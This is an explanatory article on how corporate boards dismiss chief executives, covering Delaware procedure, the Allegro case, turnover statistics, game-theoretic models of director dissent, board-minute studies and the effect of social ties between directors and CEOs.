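# Board factions, director defection and the dismissal of chief executives

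## How boards remove chief executives and how researchers measure it

A company's board of directors oversees the company and can appoint or remove its chief executive (CEO), the person who runs it. Estimates of the share of CEOs removed each year at large American companies range from about 2% to 8%, and companies seldom describe these departures as dismissals. Researchers in management, finance and economics have spent about forty years studying which CEOs lose their jobs. A smaller body of work examines how directors with private doubts find each other, who joins them, who changes sides, and why a majority sometimes breaks up after the vote. Nearly all of the evidence comes from companies listed on a stock exchange, which limits how well it applies to the boards of AI laboratories. Those boards are small, and founders, nonprofits and trusts hold powers that few listed companies grant.

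*A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) reports an average board of just over nine members in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American listed companies. The CEO also chaired the board in about half of the company-years (one company observed for one year). The other seats go mainly to independent directors, and also to representatives of large investors and a few executives. Stock-exchange rules define an independent director as one with no employment, business or family tie to the company or its CEO, so an old friend of the CEO can usually qualify.

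### The legal steps

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the state's *General Corporation Law*, the board or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) decide how long officers such as the CEO serve, and officers lose office by resignation or removal. The statute lists no grounds that a board must prove to remove them.

A board meeting needs a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. By default, this is a majority of all the directors. The charter or bylaws can require more, and the bylaws can require less, but never under a third. A majority of those present then decides, so on a board of seven, three directors can remove the CEO if only four attend. Vacancies can leave a board unable to act. In one Delaware case, the only remaining director on a three-seat board tried to issue himself 25 million shares, but he could not do so at a meeting, because there was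 no quorum, or by written consent.

Directors can act by written consent only if all of them sign. A CEO who sits on the board can block this by not signing, so a contested removal requires a meeting, which can be a conference call. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the statute has no notice rule for board meetings, so the requirements come from bylaws and court decisions. Regular scheduled meetings require no advance notice of the agenda. The rule for special meetings is less certain. Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO* reads the leading case as strongly implying, without deciding, that directors must be told of specific agenda items beforehand or the action is void.

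Removing a fellow director is harder than dismissing a CEO because that power belongs to the shareholders. They can remove directors by majority vote, with or without cause, though usually only for cause where directors serve staggered terms. A dismissed CEO may well therefore stay on the board, and one who controls enough shares can try to remove the directors who voted for the dismissal. Nonprofit corporations without shares have more freedom, since their charters can set a quorum below one third and arrange management differently.

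Justice Jacobs's opinion in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (2014), the leading case, gives an unusually full inside account of a removal, based on the trial court's findings. Eldon Klaassen, the founder and chief executive of Allegro, a maker of energy-trading software, sat on its five-member board with two directors who represented investors and two outside directors. The company had projected revenue of $85 million for 2010 but took in less than $35 million. In the summer of 2012 one outside director, Raymond Hood, told Klaassen directly that three votes would be enough to remove him. On August 7 the other four directors discussed removing him on a call without him, and Hood then asked a law firm about the consequences. In September the two outside directors warned Klaassen that his job was in jeopardy. Around the same time, one of the investors' directors asked Hood whether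 he would take over as chief executive.

By mid-October the four had decided to remove Klaassen. They held two more calls, had the lawyers draft a resolution, and agreed not to warn Klaassen, who still had access to the company's bank accounts, software and staff. At the regular meeting on November 1 they asked him to leave the room and confirmed the decision in executive session, the part of a meeting that management does not attend. They then called him back and voted, four in favour and Klaassen abstaining. Hood became interim CEO. Klaassen sued seven months later, complaining that the directors had not warned him and that Hood had emailed him a false reason for inviting the company's lawyer. The court ruled against him, holding that he had no right to advance notice at a regular meeting. It also held that any claim about the deception came too late, because he had already gone along with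 his removal by taking seats on board committees and commenting on Hood's employment terms.

Boards sometimes replace a chief executive with one of their own directors. *Behind the CEO Moment* (2026), by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart, counts 19 new S&P 1500 chief executives in 2025 who came from the company's board, the most since 2020. The firm takes this as a sign that some companies were not ready for a succession.

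Allegro also illustrates three terms that recur in the research. The four directors who voted together were a coalition, a group that agrees to vote together on keeping or removing the CEO. A faction is a lasting subgroup whose members tend to take the same side across several decisions. The two investors' directors, who had the same backers and both wanted a profitable exit, come close to one. Defection is a director's move from the side he or she was on, or was expected to be on, to the other. The outside directors fit that description fairly well, since the shareholders' agreement let the CEO designate them, subject to the investors' approval. The investors' directors had considered replacing Klaassen before, but in July they came to believe the outside directors might join them.

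### Inferring a dismissal

The events in that boardroom became public through a lawsuit. Usually outsiders see only a press release, which both sides have reasons to keep bland. Gentry and colleagues quote earlier researchers who say that companies call a forced exit voluntary so that the CEO can keep a retirement and severance package. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach obtained private board minutes and found forced exits that nobody could have identified from public information. Exits are even harder to classify when activist investors are involved. According to a Barclays count in Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes*, 32 chief executives resigned within a year of an activist campaign in 2025, up from 27 the year before, but it is unclear how many left by choice.

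Researchers therefore infer. "Forced turnover" in this literature means a departure that researchers classify as a dismissal, including resignations under pressure, and the most common way of classifying is a set of rules that Robert Parrino published in 1997. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, lay out the steps:

1. A departure is forced if the press reports that the CEO was fired or ousted, or left under pressure or over policy differences.
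2. Among the remaining CEOs under 60, a departure is forced if the stated reason is something other than death, poor health or another job. It is also forced if the CEO "retires" without announcing it at least six months ahead.
3. The researcher then rechecks the cases from step 2 and moves some back to voluntary: those where the press convincingly gives a personal or business reason unrelated to the company's activities, and those where the CEO stays or becomes chairman.

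The age cutoff strongly affects which departures count as dismissals. A 62-year-old CEO whom the board quietly eases out is counted as retired. Other studies use cruder proxies for dismissal, such as any exit before 65 or any exit where the CEO also leaves the board. *CEO Succession Practices* (2019), from the business research group The Conference Board, uses departure before 64 as part of its rule. It reports 12 dismissals at S&P 500 companies in 2018, five of them tied to #MeToo allegations.

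Ray Irani's exit from Occidental Petroleum shows how the proxies can fail. Irani was 75 and became executive chairman, so both the age test and the board-seat test classify his exit as voluntary, as does one published data set. But large institutional investors had been demanding change, and Gentry and colleagues conclude that it was a negotiated ouster, softened by his shareholding and two decades in charge.

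Coders read news coverage and regulatory filings on 4,141 departures and put each into one of eight categories, with links to the sources so that others could check. They counted 870 CEOs who lost their jobs over performance and 153 over personal conduct, together about a quarter of the total. Excluding mergers, interim chiefs and undocumented cases raises the share to 30%. An independent coder who redid 200 cases agreed 87% of the time. The data are open, and a later release, the *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021), covers more years.

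Gentry and colleagues compared their coding with three data sets behind published papers. Correlations between pairs of data sets ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical coding, and the codings conflicted in 10% to 25% of cases. These differences affect results. A fall from the 75th to the 25th percentile of stock performance is associated with a 52% higher chance of dismissal in their data and a 68% higher chance in one of the others. Downgrades by stock analysts predict dismissal in three of the four data sets but have no visible effect in the fourth. There is therefore some reason to doubt a modest finding about dismissals that rests on a single coding.

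### How often it happens

*Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) uses a forced-turnover rate of about 2% a year at the largest American companies between 1970 and 2006. Jenter and Lewellen, applying Parrino's rules to later years and a wider set of companies, get 2.8%. The newest figures come from exechange, a data firm that scores each departure for signs that the chief executive was forced out. Its *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* classifies about 33% of departures between 2017 and 2025 as forced, with a low of 18.7% in 2017, 36.8% in 2018 and a record in 2024. *Why are CEO Departures Rising at Successful Companies?*, in Business Chief, cites The Conference Board's 2025 departure rates of 11% for companies in the Russell 3000 index and a projected 13% for the S&P 500. If a third of those departures were forced, the annual rate would be roughly 4%, but this is only a rough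 guide because the two sources differ in coverage.

Jenter and Lewellen doubt that sorting departures one by one can work at all, and propose a way around it. They ask how many departures would not have happened had the company done well. Some CEOs leave whatever the results, through age, illness or boredom, and the departure rate at the best-performing companies shows how many. Anything above that rate at worse-performing companies they call performance-induced turnover. If P(x) is the chance of any departure at performance level x, and P₀ the chance at the top, then

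performance-induced turnover at x = (P(x) − P₀) / (1 − P₀).

The departure rate is 18.7% a year in the worst-performing tenth of companies and 7.7% in the best. If none of the departures in the best tenth are performance-induced, the rate of performance-induced departures in the worst tenth is (0.187 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or about 12% a year. The denominator allows for CEOs who would have left in the same year both for poor performance and for other reasons. Across all companies, performance-induced departures average 4.4% a year, or 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for performance-induced departures in the best tenth, gives 6.4% a year and 55%.

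| Who counted | Companies and years | Share of CEOs per year | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, forced | Largest US companies, 1970–2006 | 2% | 17% |
| Jenter and Lewellen, forced by Parrino's rules | S&P 1500 companies, 1993–2010 | 2.8% | 24% |
| Gentry and colleagues, dismissals | S&P 1500 companies, 2000–2018 | 6% | 25% |
| Three earlier data sets in the same comparison | Various | 4–8% | 23–30% |
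| exechange, forced | 2017–2025 | – | about 33% |
| Jenter and Lewellen, performance-induced | S&P 1500 companies, 1993–2011 | 4.4–6.4% | 38–55% |

The last row measures something different from the others, because it includes CEOs who chose to quit after bad results and excludes those whom boards fired over a scandal in a good year. Still, it is hard to believe that the departures labelled "voluntary" all were, because their rate doubles from 6.8% a year among the very best performers to 13.7% among the very worst.

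Performance-induced turnover gives less reason than Parrino's rules do to think that founder CEOs are entrenched, meaning able to keep jobs that shareholders would rather end. It is 7.9% for founders and 6.9% for other CEOs, though the difference is not statistically significant. By Parrino's rules, boards force out founders slightly less often than others (2.5% against 3.1% a year). Jenter and Lewellen suspect that founders do leave after poor results, but that boards rarely fire them openly.

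### Turnover-performance sensitivity

Much of the research on boards relies on turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much the chance of dismissal rises as company performance falls. For example, a weak board might have a 2% chance of dismissing its CEO after a year in the top tenth of performers and a 4% chance after a year in the bottom tenth, while a strict board's chance rises from 2% to 12%. Their sensitivities are 2 and 10 percentage points. Over four consecutive years in the bottom tenth, the first CEO would have an 85% chance of keeping the job and the second a 60% chance. In the older studies that Jenter and Lewellen review, the gap for forced turnover is 2 to 6 points.

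Researchers usually take a high sensitivity of dismissals to performance as a sign of good monitoring, but it may not be one. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) studied 875 forced departures and found that boards fire CEOs more often after the whole industry has done badly, which no CEO controls. In *Do the right thing?*, Fisman and colleagues (2014) argue that shareholder pressure can push boards into firing the wrong person. The measure also requires a share price or something like it. Private companies have no daily share price, and it is not obvious what "performance" would mean for a nonprofit.

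### Why boards fire so few

Taylor asked whether a dismissal rate of 2% a year is too low. To estimate what the rate should be, he built a model in which a board learns about its CEO's ability year by year, from profits and from everything else directors see, such as market share or projects that have not yet earned anything. Each year the board either keeps the CEO or pays to hire a replacement of unknown ability.

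Dismissing a chief executive burdens both the company and its directors. The company pays for severance and a search firm and suffers disruption, which lowers profits and so partly shows up in the accounts. The directors face stress, lost time and the loss of an ally or friend, none of which the accounts record. Taylor infers the directors' reluctance from how rarely they fire chief executives, by estimating how strong it must be to produce a dismissal rate of 2%, given what boards appear to know and what a change costs the company.

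Taylor estimates that boards are very reluctant to fire chief executives. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that boards act as if a firing costs $1.3 billion, of which $300 million is the company's cost and $1 billion the directors' own. In his model, removing the directors' part would raise the firing rate from 2% to 13% and shareholder value by 3%. Taylor's own summary gives a much more cautious total of "at least $200 million", so the dollar figures are best treated as rough. In both accounts, most of the cost is the directors' own. That part was close to zero in the larger half of the S&P 500. Taylor suggests this may be because directors there have more public reputation to protect.

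The estimate also depends on how dismissals are counted. Taylor's rules miss CEOs who leave with six months' notice, and Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011) quotes him admitting that they probably understate the true rate. If boards quietly push out two or three times as many CEOs as the rules catch, which is consistent with Jenter and Lewellen's numbers, much less reluctance among directors would explain the data. The model also does not show that reluctance is bad for shareholders overall, since they may accept a friendly board to attract a good CEO.

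### Evidence about a closed room

Taylor's model treats the board as one decision-maker. To see directors as individuals who persuade, hesitate and switch, researchers have had to use other kinds of evidence as well, and each gives a partial view:

- Archival data on departures, share prices and board membership cover thousands of companies and show who lost the job and when, but nothing of how anyone voted.
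- Recorded votes, where companies have to publish them, show who broke ranks openly. They miss the directors who gave way before the meeting.
- Minutes show what a board discussed and decided, in wording that someone chose with care.
- Surveys can reach doubts that directors never voiced, among those willing to answer.
- Interviews give sequence and motive, as the participants remember them or would like to.
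- Formal models work out what directors would do if they wanted certain things; whether they want them is a separate question.
- Cases such as Allegro's can follow a removal call by call, though the best-documented ones tend to be those that ended in a fight.

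## How directors assemble a majority against a chief executive

The four directors at Allegro took almost three months to get from their first joint call to a vote, and did most of the work outside board meetings. Accounts of other removals describe much the same steps. Something goes wrong at the company, and individual directors begin to doubt the CEO. Two of them cautiously compare views, one takes the lead, and the doubters pool what they know. They then meet without the CEO, find a successor and vote. No large study appears to have followed this sequence from start to finish, and there is far more evidence for some steps than for others.

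### From a trigger to a vote

Boards usually start to reconsider a CEO when results fall short of their expectations, which outsiders rarely know. In *Monitoring Managers*, Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist (2010) had data on those expectations for 473 mostly private-sector companies in formerly communist countries, all backed by private equity funds. Boards fired CEOs when performance fell below the board's expectations, especially once evidence of incompetence had mounted. They did not fire CEOs for honest mistakes or for setbacks they thought the CEO could not control. These boards look more discerning than the ones Jenter and Kanaan studied, which fired more CEOs after industry-wide slumps. Directors who represent a fund have a large stake and probably see more of the company, so the finding may not apply to the boards of ordinary listed companies.

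Huang, Maharjan and Thakor find in *Disagreement-induced CEO turnover* that companies sometimes replace CEOs whose decisions investors disagree with, even after allowing for performance. Executives can also start the move to replace a CEO by bringing complaints to the board.

The main evidence on the next steps, in which directors sound each other out and someone takes the lead, comes from British interviews in the 1990s. Andrew Pettigrew and Terry McNulty interviewed part-time chairmen and non-executive directors (directors with no management job) of large companies. In *Power and Influence in and Around the Boardroom* (1995), they concluded that a director's influence depends on circumstances, on the sources of power available, and on the will and skill to use them. A director who could assemble a majority may therefore not try to.

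McNulty and Pettigrew (1996), in *The Contribution, Power and Influence of Part-time Board Members*, drew on 29 of these interviews to compare how board members influence decisions. Chairmen did so most by asserting themselves, using their authority as leaders of the board. Non-executive directors, who had less authority, relied most on persuasion and on forming coalitions, through relationships with people inside and outside the boardroom. The interviewees said they had influenced the hiring and firing of board members, and not only in a crisis. *Strategist on the Board* (McNulty and Pettigrew, 1999) also found that informal talk between board meetings affects how far part-time members get involved in strategy.

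This supports the general idea that non-executives build coalitions in private. It does not establish the order of events, or that the first conversations usually involve only two people. The interviewees were also describing their own influence, which people tend to overrate. The British findings suggest that the chairman takes the lead, but at many American companies the CEO is also the chairman, so someone with less formal authority has to start, as Hood did at Allegro. Nobody seems to have counted who usually starts the process.

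Directors who doubt the CEO also need facts, and the CEO controls many of them. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, studied the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. Their 2011 working paper describes a young CEO who was good at launching projects and finding money for them but poor at daily management and staff relations. The operating figures that the board regularly received got so bad that the CEO stopped reporting them. After many months the directors agreed among themselves, apparently without a vote, that the company needed someone else, and several of them told the CEO so. The CEO found a good job elsewhere, and the company announced the move with thanks.

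Meeting without the CEO would have been a major departure from usual practice in the Israeli companies, where the CEO attended virtually every meeting of the board and its committees. An executive session lets directors speak without the CEO listening, but their colleagues still hear them. Malenko (2011) models board communication, including executive sessions and open ballots, and points out that even fully independent directors who want the best for shareholders may be reluctant to contradict the prevailing view.

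Directors sometimes discuss a successor before they agree to remove the chief executive. At Allegro, the subject came up weeks before the four had decided on a removal. A ready candidate makes a majority easier to assemble, because directors who doubt the CEO may doubt an unknown replacement just as much. The evidence for this is indirect. Parrino found that forced departures and outside successors are both more common in industries made up of similar companies, where a board can more easily compare its CEO with others and hire from a competitor, but he did not observe when boards began to search.

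### Why doubts stay private

Most directors on a board may privately doubt the CEO while each believes the others do not. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Pluralistic ignorance*, a history of the idea, traces it to the social psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s. Management researchers took it up much later.

According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, James Westphal and Michael Bednar, then at the University of Texas at Austin, surveyed outside directors of more than 200 midsized public corporations and published the results in June 2005. They examined how directors' willingness to voice doubts about company strategy varied with their colleagues' behaviour, the company's performance and the make-up of the board. At companies that were doing badly, outside directors tended to keep their doubts to themselves if nobody else was expressing any. Their silence then discouraged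 the remaining directors from speaking up, and the company carried on with a weak strategy.

Directors were most likely to keep quiet about their doubts on boards whose members had few friendships with each other and differed in gender, education and work background. Benoît Monin, a Stanford psychologist who also studies the phenomenon, found that result the most interesting, because people usually blame silence on groups that are too close. Friends on a board seem to find it easier to admit a doubt. Monin and the two researchers agreed that social ties can also suppress doubts, and that nobody had yet worked out when ties have one effect or the other.

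The survey covered strategy and did not test whether directors also keep quiet about the CEO. Presumably they do so at least as much, because proposing to fire the CEO is riskier than criticising the CEO's strategy.

The same article describes the board of a Denver nonprofit public health group, where an outspoken member proposed running an illegal needle exchange in the mid-1990s. The other eight members were uneasy, but none of them objected during months of meetings on how to do it. "I didn't think anyone else felt the same way I did," said Mary Seawell, the vice president. When she finally spoke up, several others quickly agreed. The quarrel that followed started the group's collapse.

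Directors' silence is not always due to timidity or poor judgement. Bjerring and Hansen argue that pluralistic ignorance can arise among rational people. A director who hears no criticism has some reason to infer that colleagues are content, and cannot tell that they are quiet for the same reason. Economists have also modelled boards whose members make no mistakes about each other, and even these boards keep CEOs they should fire.

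### When a losing dissenter can be expelled

*Board effectiveness and board dissent* (Warther, 1998) presents an early model of this kind, in which the players are the CEO and a board of two. A director who indicates that the CEO, or a project the CEO proposes, is of poor quality risks being removed from the board. Directors value their seats, so they are reluctant to oppose management. In equilibrium, where each player's choice is the best response to the others', the board often votes unanimously in management's favour.

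A simplified version shows the calculation. Suppose both directors must vote against the CEO for a removal to succeed, and that a lone opponent loses the seat. A successful removal is worth g to each director and the seat is worth s. If p is the chance that the colleague will also vote against the CEO, opposing is worthwhile when

p × g ≥ (1 − p) × s.

If a director values keeping their seat three times as much as removing the CEO, they will vote for removal only if they are at least 75% sure that their colleague will too. A director who is convinced that the CEO is bad but only 60% sure of the colleague's vote will therefore vote to keep the CEO. If the colleague reasons the same way, they will vote 2–0 to keep a CEO whom both would like to remove.

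The model predicts that boards will nearly always support management in recorded votes, and that these votes reveal little about what directors think. However, the model has only two directors, so it explains little about how larger boards coordinate or what happens when everyone receives the same news.

### Five directors with the same doubt

Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu (2012), in *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, extend the idea to a board of any size. Their working paper sets out the game in four steps:

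1. Each director receives a private signal about whether the CEO is good or bad. The signal is right more often than not.
2. The directors discuss the CEO. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to report the signal honestly. There is some chance that the CEO later learns who said what.
3. They vote, and a simple majority fires the CEO. The board then hires a replacement, who may also turn out good or bad.
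4. Everyone learns how good the company's CEO really is.

Every director loses q under a bad CEO, mainly because the director's shares fall in value, though q can include lost reputation. A director who votes against the CEO and loses bears a dissent cost, c, because the CEO may not renominate the director or other directors may see the director as a troublemaker. A director who speaks against a CEO who survives also bears c if the CEO finds out, which happens with probability ρ, so the expected cost of speaking is ρ × c.

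When dissent costs nothing, directors report honestly and vote on everything the board collectively knows, and adding directors always improves the decision. When it has a cost, a director with a bad signal has to weigh two outcomes. Let P be the chance, as that director sees it, that a majority of the board has bad signals. Honest discussion can be an equilibrium if

P × (gain from replacing the CEO) ≥ (1 − P) × (expected penalty for speaking).

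The gain is q multiplied by how much more likely the present CEO is to be bad than a replacement. If the condition fails, every director reports a good opinion of the CEO and votes to keep the CEO, whatever they privately believe.

Suppose all five directors on a board have received a bad signal about the CEO, signals are right 70% of the time, and half of all potential CEOs are good. Each director then believes the CEO has a 70% chance of being bad, compared with 50% for a replacement. A bad CEO would cost each director $100,000, so a successful removal, which lowers the chance of having one by 20 percentage points, is worth $20,000 to each of them. A director caught opposing a CEO who survives would lose $160,000 in fees and standing. The chance of being caught is 50%, so the expected penalty if the CEO survives is $80,000.

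A director needs at least two allies among the other four, and will speak only if the chance of having them seems to be at least 80,000 / (80,000 + 20,000), or 80%. Two or more of the four colleagues will have bad signals 92% of the time if the CEO is bad and 35% of the time if the CEO is good. Weighting these by the 70% chance that the CEO is bad and the 30% chance that the CEO is good gives about 75%, just below the 80% needed. Although all five directors doubt the CEO, they therefore keep quiet and vote 5–0 to keep the CEO.

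Unlike the directors in Westphal and Bednar's survey, these directors do not think they are alone in their doubt. Each believes that a majority probably shares it, but a probable majority is not enough when losing would hurt them four times as much as winning would help.

Now suppose the company publishes weak results, of a kind that appear 60% of the time under a bad CEO and 40% of the time under a good one. Every director sees them and knows that the others have too. The chance that the CEO is bad rises to 78%. This makes a removal more valuable, so a director needs to be only 74% sure of having two allies before speaking. The results also make allies more likely, so each director is now 79% sure of having them. All five speak and vote 5–0 to fire the CEO. The results reversed every director's vote, although they raised each director's estimate that the CEO is bad by only eight percentage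 points.

A private conversation between two directors can have an even larger effect. The model does not include such conversations, but the same arithmetic applies if the two trust each other enough to be candid.

| What a director learns | Chance that the CEO is bad | Certainty of a majority needed | Certainty held | Speaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the director's own signal | 70% | 80% | 75% | No |
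| Weak public results | 78% | 74% | 79% | Yes |
| Strong public results | 61% | 88% | 69% | No |
| One colleague has the same doubt | 84% | 70% | 92% | Yes |

After one honest exchange, the pair need only one more ally from the remaining three, and each has a second opinion on the CEO. A director therefore has good reason to begin with the colleague least likely to repeat the conversation, which fits the importance that McNulty and Pettigrew's interviewees gave to personal relationships.

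Strong results can keep directors from speaking when they otherwise would have. If the expected penalty were $40,000, the five would need to be only 67% sure of a majority and would speak on their own signals. After a good quarter, they would need to be 79% sure but would be only 69% sure, so they would stay quiet. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu conclude that a board can make worse decisions with weak public information about performance than with none.

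The condition overstates how easy it is for directors to be honest, because it counts the whole benefit of a removal for each director, even when the other four would have removed the chief executive anyway. If directors count only the cases in which their own report decides the outcome, the largest expected penalty at which the five would speak falls from $59,000 to about $21,000. Weak results still raise that limit, to about $35,000, but they would no longer be enough in the example above.

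Meeting the condition does not guarantee honesty either. If each director expects the other four to back the CEO regardless, speaking up achieves nothing and may harm the director who does it, so silence remains an equilibrium. A board can therefore stay quiet out of habit even when its members could safely be frank. Someone has to change what the directors expect of each other, and doing so may be the most useful contribution of a director who takes the lead.

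### Which boards act, and when

The model predicts that boards will fire bad CEOs more readily when directors own more shares, when the CEO has less power to punish them, and when good replacements are available. The published version also includes the cost of finding a replacement. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu suggest guaranteeing directors' seats for a period and keeping CEOs out of director selection. A secret ballot would not necessarily help, since a CEO who does not know who opposed them can try to replace the whole board. Directors of a nonprofit own no shares in it, so q, what they personally stand to lose from a bad CEO, consists of their reputation and any other personal stakes. The model implies that they would be quieter than directors with large shareholdings, unless the CEO also has little power over them.

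Its predictions about who should sit on the board are less conventional. Executives on the board, or insiders, know more about the CEO than outsiders do, but they risk more by opposing the CEO because their careers depend on him or her. Replacing a few insiders with outsiders can give the rest enough confidence to be honest. In one example with eleven seats, the best board has nine insiders and two outsiders. This result depends heavily on how much directors are assumed to risk by opposing the CEO, and if insiders would never speak up, an all-outsider board is better.

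A larger board has more information about the CEO, but directors who doubt the CEO need more votes to form a majority. If directors' signals are accurate enough, a director with an unfavorable signal expects most additional directors to have one too, so a larger board makes it easier to be honest. If signals are poor and the CEO started with a strong reputation, the director expects additional directors to side with the CEO, so a larger board makes honesty harder.

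To explain why boards often act so late, Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu add a second vote to their model, held after reliable news about the CEO becomes public. Waiting for that vote costs directors money, because a bad CEO does more damage in the meantime. But it also makes dissent safer, because once the damage is public, each director can be fairly sure that the others will vote the same way. Boards always wait if the penalty for dissent is large relative to the directors' shareholdings, while other boards sometimes act before the news arrives.

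In a well-known case of delay, the General Motors board removed the CEO, Robert Stempel, in 1992, after the company had reported losses of $6.5 billion over the previous two years. The economist Michael Jensen, whom Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu quote, thought this celebrated boardroom revolt came so late that it showed the failure of the company's governance.

Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu also cite Ertugrul and Krishnan, who found that boards which dismiss CEOs before the share price has fallen far have directors who own more shares and receive a larger part of their pay in equity. The model predicts this, but the finding is weak evidence for its account of why boards hesitate. Directors with more money at stake might act sooner because they pay closer attention, whether or not they fear being outvoted. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what directors privately believed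 before they voted, and company records seldom contain that.

### What minutes show about disagreement

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied the minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies, covering one year for each company between 2007 and 2009. The minutes record what each person said as well as how the board voted, which gave them a closer view of boards than most researchers have had. Boards went against the CEO in 2.5% of cases, completely in 0.9% and partially in about 1.5%. On average across the companies, 3.3% of votes were not unanimous.

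Directors disagreed much more in discussions than in votes. They often argued before a vote, and in many cases those in the minority then voted with the majority even though the minutes show that they had not been persuaded. They knew by then that they would lose, so voting against would have changed only their relations with the CEO and their colleagues.

Unanimous votes against a CEO have a similar explanation. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, directors who have talked honestly all have the same information by the time they vote, so they vote the same way and none of them incurs the penalty for being on the losing side. On real boards, a director who still prefers the CEO also has little to gain by opposing a majority that has already formed. The four directors at Allegro had settled the matter on their calls before the meeting. A 5–0 vote may follow weeks in which two of the five directors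 were undecided.

Counting votes also misses disagreements that end before anyone votes. At two of the Israeli companies, the board thought the CEO's proposed budget was far too large. One board insisted on cuts and got them, which the researchers recorded as a decision against the CEO. At the other, the CEO replied that interfering in the budget came close to a vote of no confidence. This turned a question about spending into one about whether the board was ready to dismiss the CEO. It was not, so the directors approved the budget unchanged, and their decision counts as agreement.

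CEOs can also keep a question from coming to a vote. When one company lost a major strategic partner, the CEO chose a new one and told the board afterwards. Two meetings later the directors approved the legal papers, the only decision they were asked to make. Across the sample, boards had only one option to consider in 99% of the issues they discussed.

In 63% of meetings, though, the directors asked for more information, took an initiative or departed from the CEO's proposal at least once. They rejected 4.5% of proposals on personnel and benefits but only 1% of those on business matters. Directors also tended to split among themselves on the same subjects on which boards opposed the CEO. Each additional director at a meeting raised the likelihood of a split vote by 28% and of a decision against the CEO by 20%. On this evidence, larger boards are somewhat more willing to disagree openly,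 but it remains unclear whether they find it easier to fire a CEO.

Warther's model depends mainly on the CEO's power to expel opponents from the board, and the CEOs of these companies had no direct power to do so. Government ministers appointed the directors, and by law the CEO could not sit on the board. The directors still hardly ever voted against management, so their near-unanimity does not confirm the model. Much of their business was routine, and they may have agreed with most of it. They may also have disliked open conflict or feared that the CEO would quit. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach accept that their figures fit both models in which directors hide their differences and models that treat the board as having a single opinion.

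The sample is also small and unusual. The state owned nine of the eleven companies outright, and directors received only $185 to $350 for each meeting and no shares that would gain value under a better CEO. The researchers expect directors with money at stake to be more active. But interview studies of large American companies describe the same reluctance to confront a CEO, so state ownership is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

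At least two of the four CEO departures in the sample were forced exits that looked voluntary from outside, but the sample is far too small to show how often this happens. Cornelli and her colleagues learned about departures from the private equity investors themselves rather than the press, and classed 94% of them as forced. The rate at listed companies is surely lower, because private equity funds often buy a company intending to replace its CEO, but the investors would have known about pressure that no newspaper reported.

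## Social ties and subgroups on the board

Friendships among directors seem to make doubts about the chief executive easier to admit, while a friendship with the CEO probably makes them harder to admit. To find such friendships, researchers search biographies for places where directors and CEOs could have met. They then compare how often boards with many ties and boards with few ties fire the CEO.

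Studies of social ties use data on directors' biographies and the board's decision, but not on how each director voted. If boards full of the CEO's friends fire fewer CEOs, these data can't distinguish between three explanations. The friends may have opposed a dismissal that the other directors wanted, the other directors may have expected to lose a vote and said nothing, or nobody may have wanted the CEO gone.

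### Friends of the chief executive

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, collected by hand the backgrounds of directors and CEOs at Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They checked whether each director shared a university, military service, region of origin, academic discipline or industry with the CEO. Independent directors, as defined by stock-exchange rules, held a majority on 87% of the boards. The figure fell to 62% when Hwang and Kim also required independent directors to have no social ties to the CEO.

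The drug distributor Cardinal Health had 13 directors in 2000, ten of whom were independent of the CEO by the usual rules. One of the ten came from the CEO's home town, had graduated from the same university and had given the CEO's son a job at his own firm. Another had studied the same subject as the CEO at the same university. Three more had other informal ties, which left five of the 13 directors with no formal or informal tie to the CEO.

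Among boards with an independent majority by the usual rules, Hwang and Kim found that CEO turnover was less sensitive to performance where counting social ties removed that majority. Boards with a majority free of both conventional and social ties paid the CEO $3.3 million a year less on average, when average CEO pay was $12.8 million. A majority that was independent only by the usual rules made no significant difference to pay.

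Some of these ties are very loose. Two people who both studied economics, or both grew up in the Midwest, may never have met. Hwang and Kim argue that people with similar backgrounds meet more often and understand each other more easily. But a loose tie can also be a proxy for something else, such as an industry so specialised that the CEO and the directors all have to come from it.

France's business elite is easier to map, because a few selective colleges, the grandes écoles, educate much of it. Nguyen (2012), in *Does the Rolodex Matter?*, used a directory of French managers to trace which directors and CEOs had studied or worked together. The sample was 2,536 half-yearly observations of the largest listed French companies between 1994 and 2001 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *It's not what you know, it's who you know*, 2012). After equally poor performance, boards were just over a third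 as likely to fire a CEO who was connected to them as one who wasn't.

According to IEDP's summary, *Corporate Governance and the Old Boys' Network*, Nguyen argues that members of a network go easy on each other because they fear reprisals or a loss of reputation. This is much like the dissent cost in Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, except that the penalty comes from people outside the company and can follow a director to other boards. The penalty may also continue after the CEO is removed. Only 62% of the ousted French CEOs found new employment, but the connected ones were more likely to find a new and better job. A director who helps to remove a well-connected CEO may therefore encounter that person again in a position to retaliate.

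Directors have their own networks, which can work against a CEO. Petrou, Procopiou and colleagues (2025), in *The Boardroom Battleground*, treat a dismissal as a contest in which both sides draw on their positions in the network of directors and top executives. A person is central in this network if they have many links, or links to people who are well placed. The data cover companies in ExecuComp, a database of American executives, from 2000 to 2018. The model estimates how each factor changes the chance, at any given time, that the board dismisses a sitting CEO.

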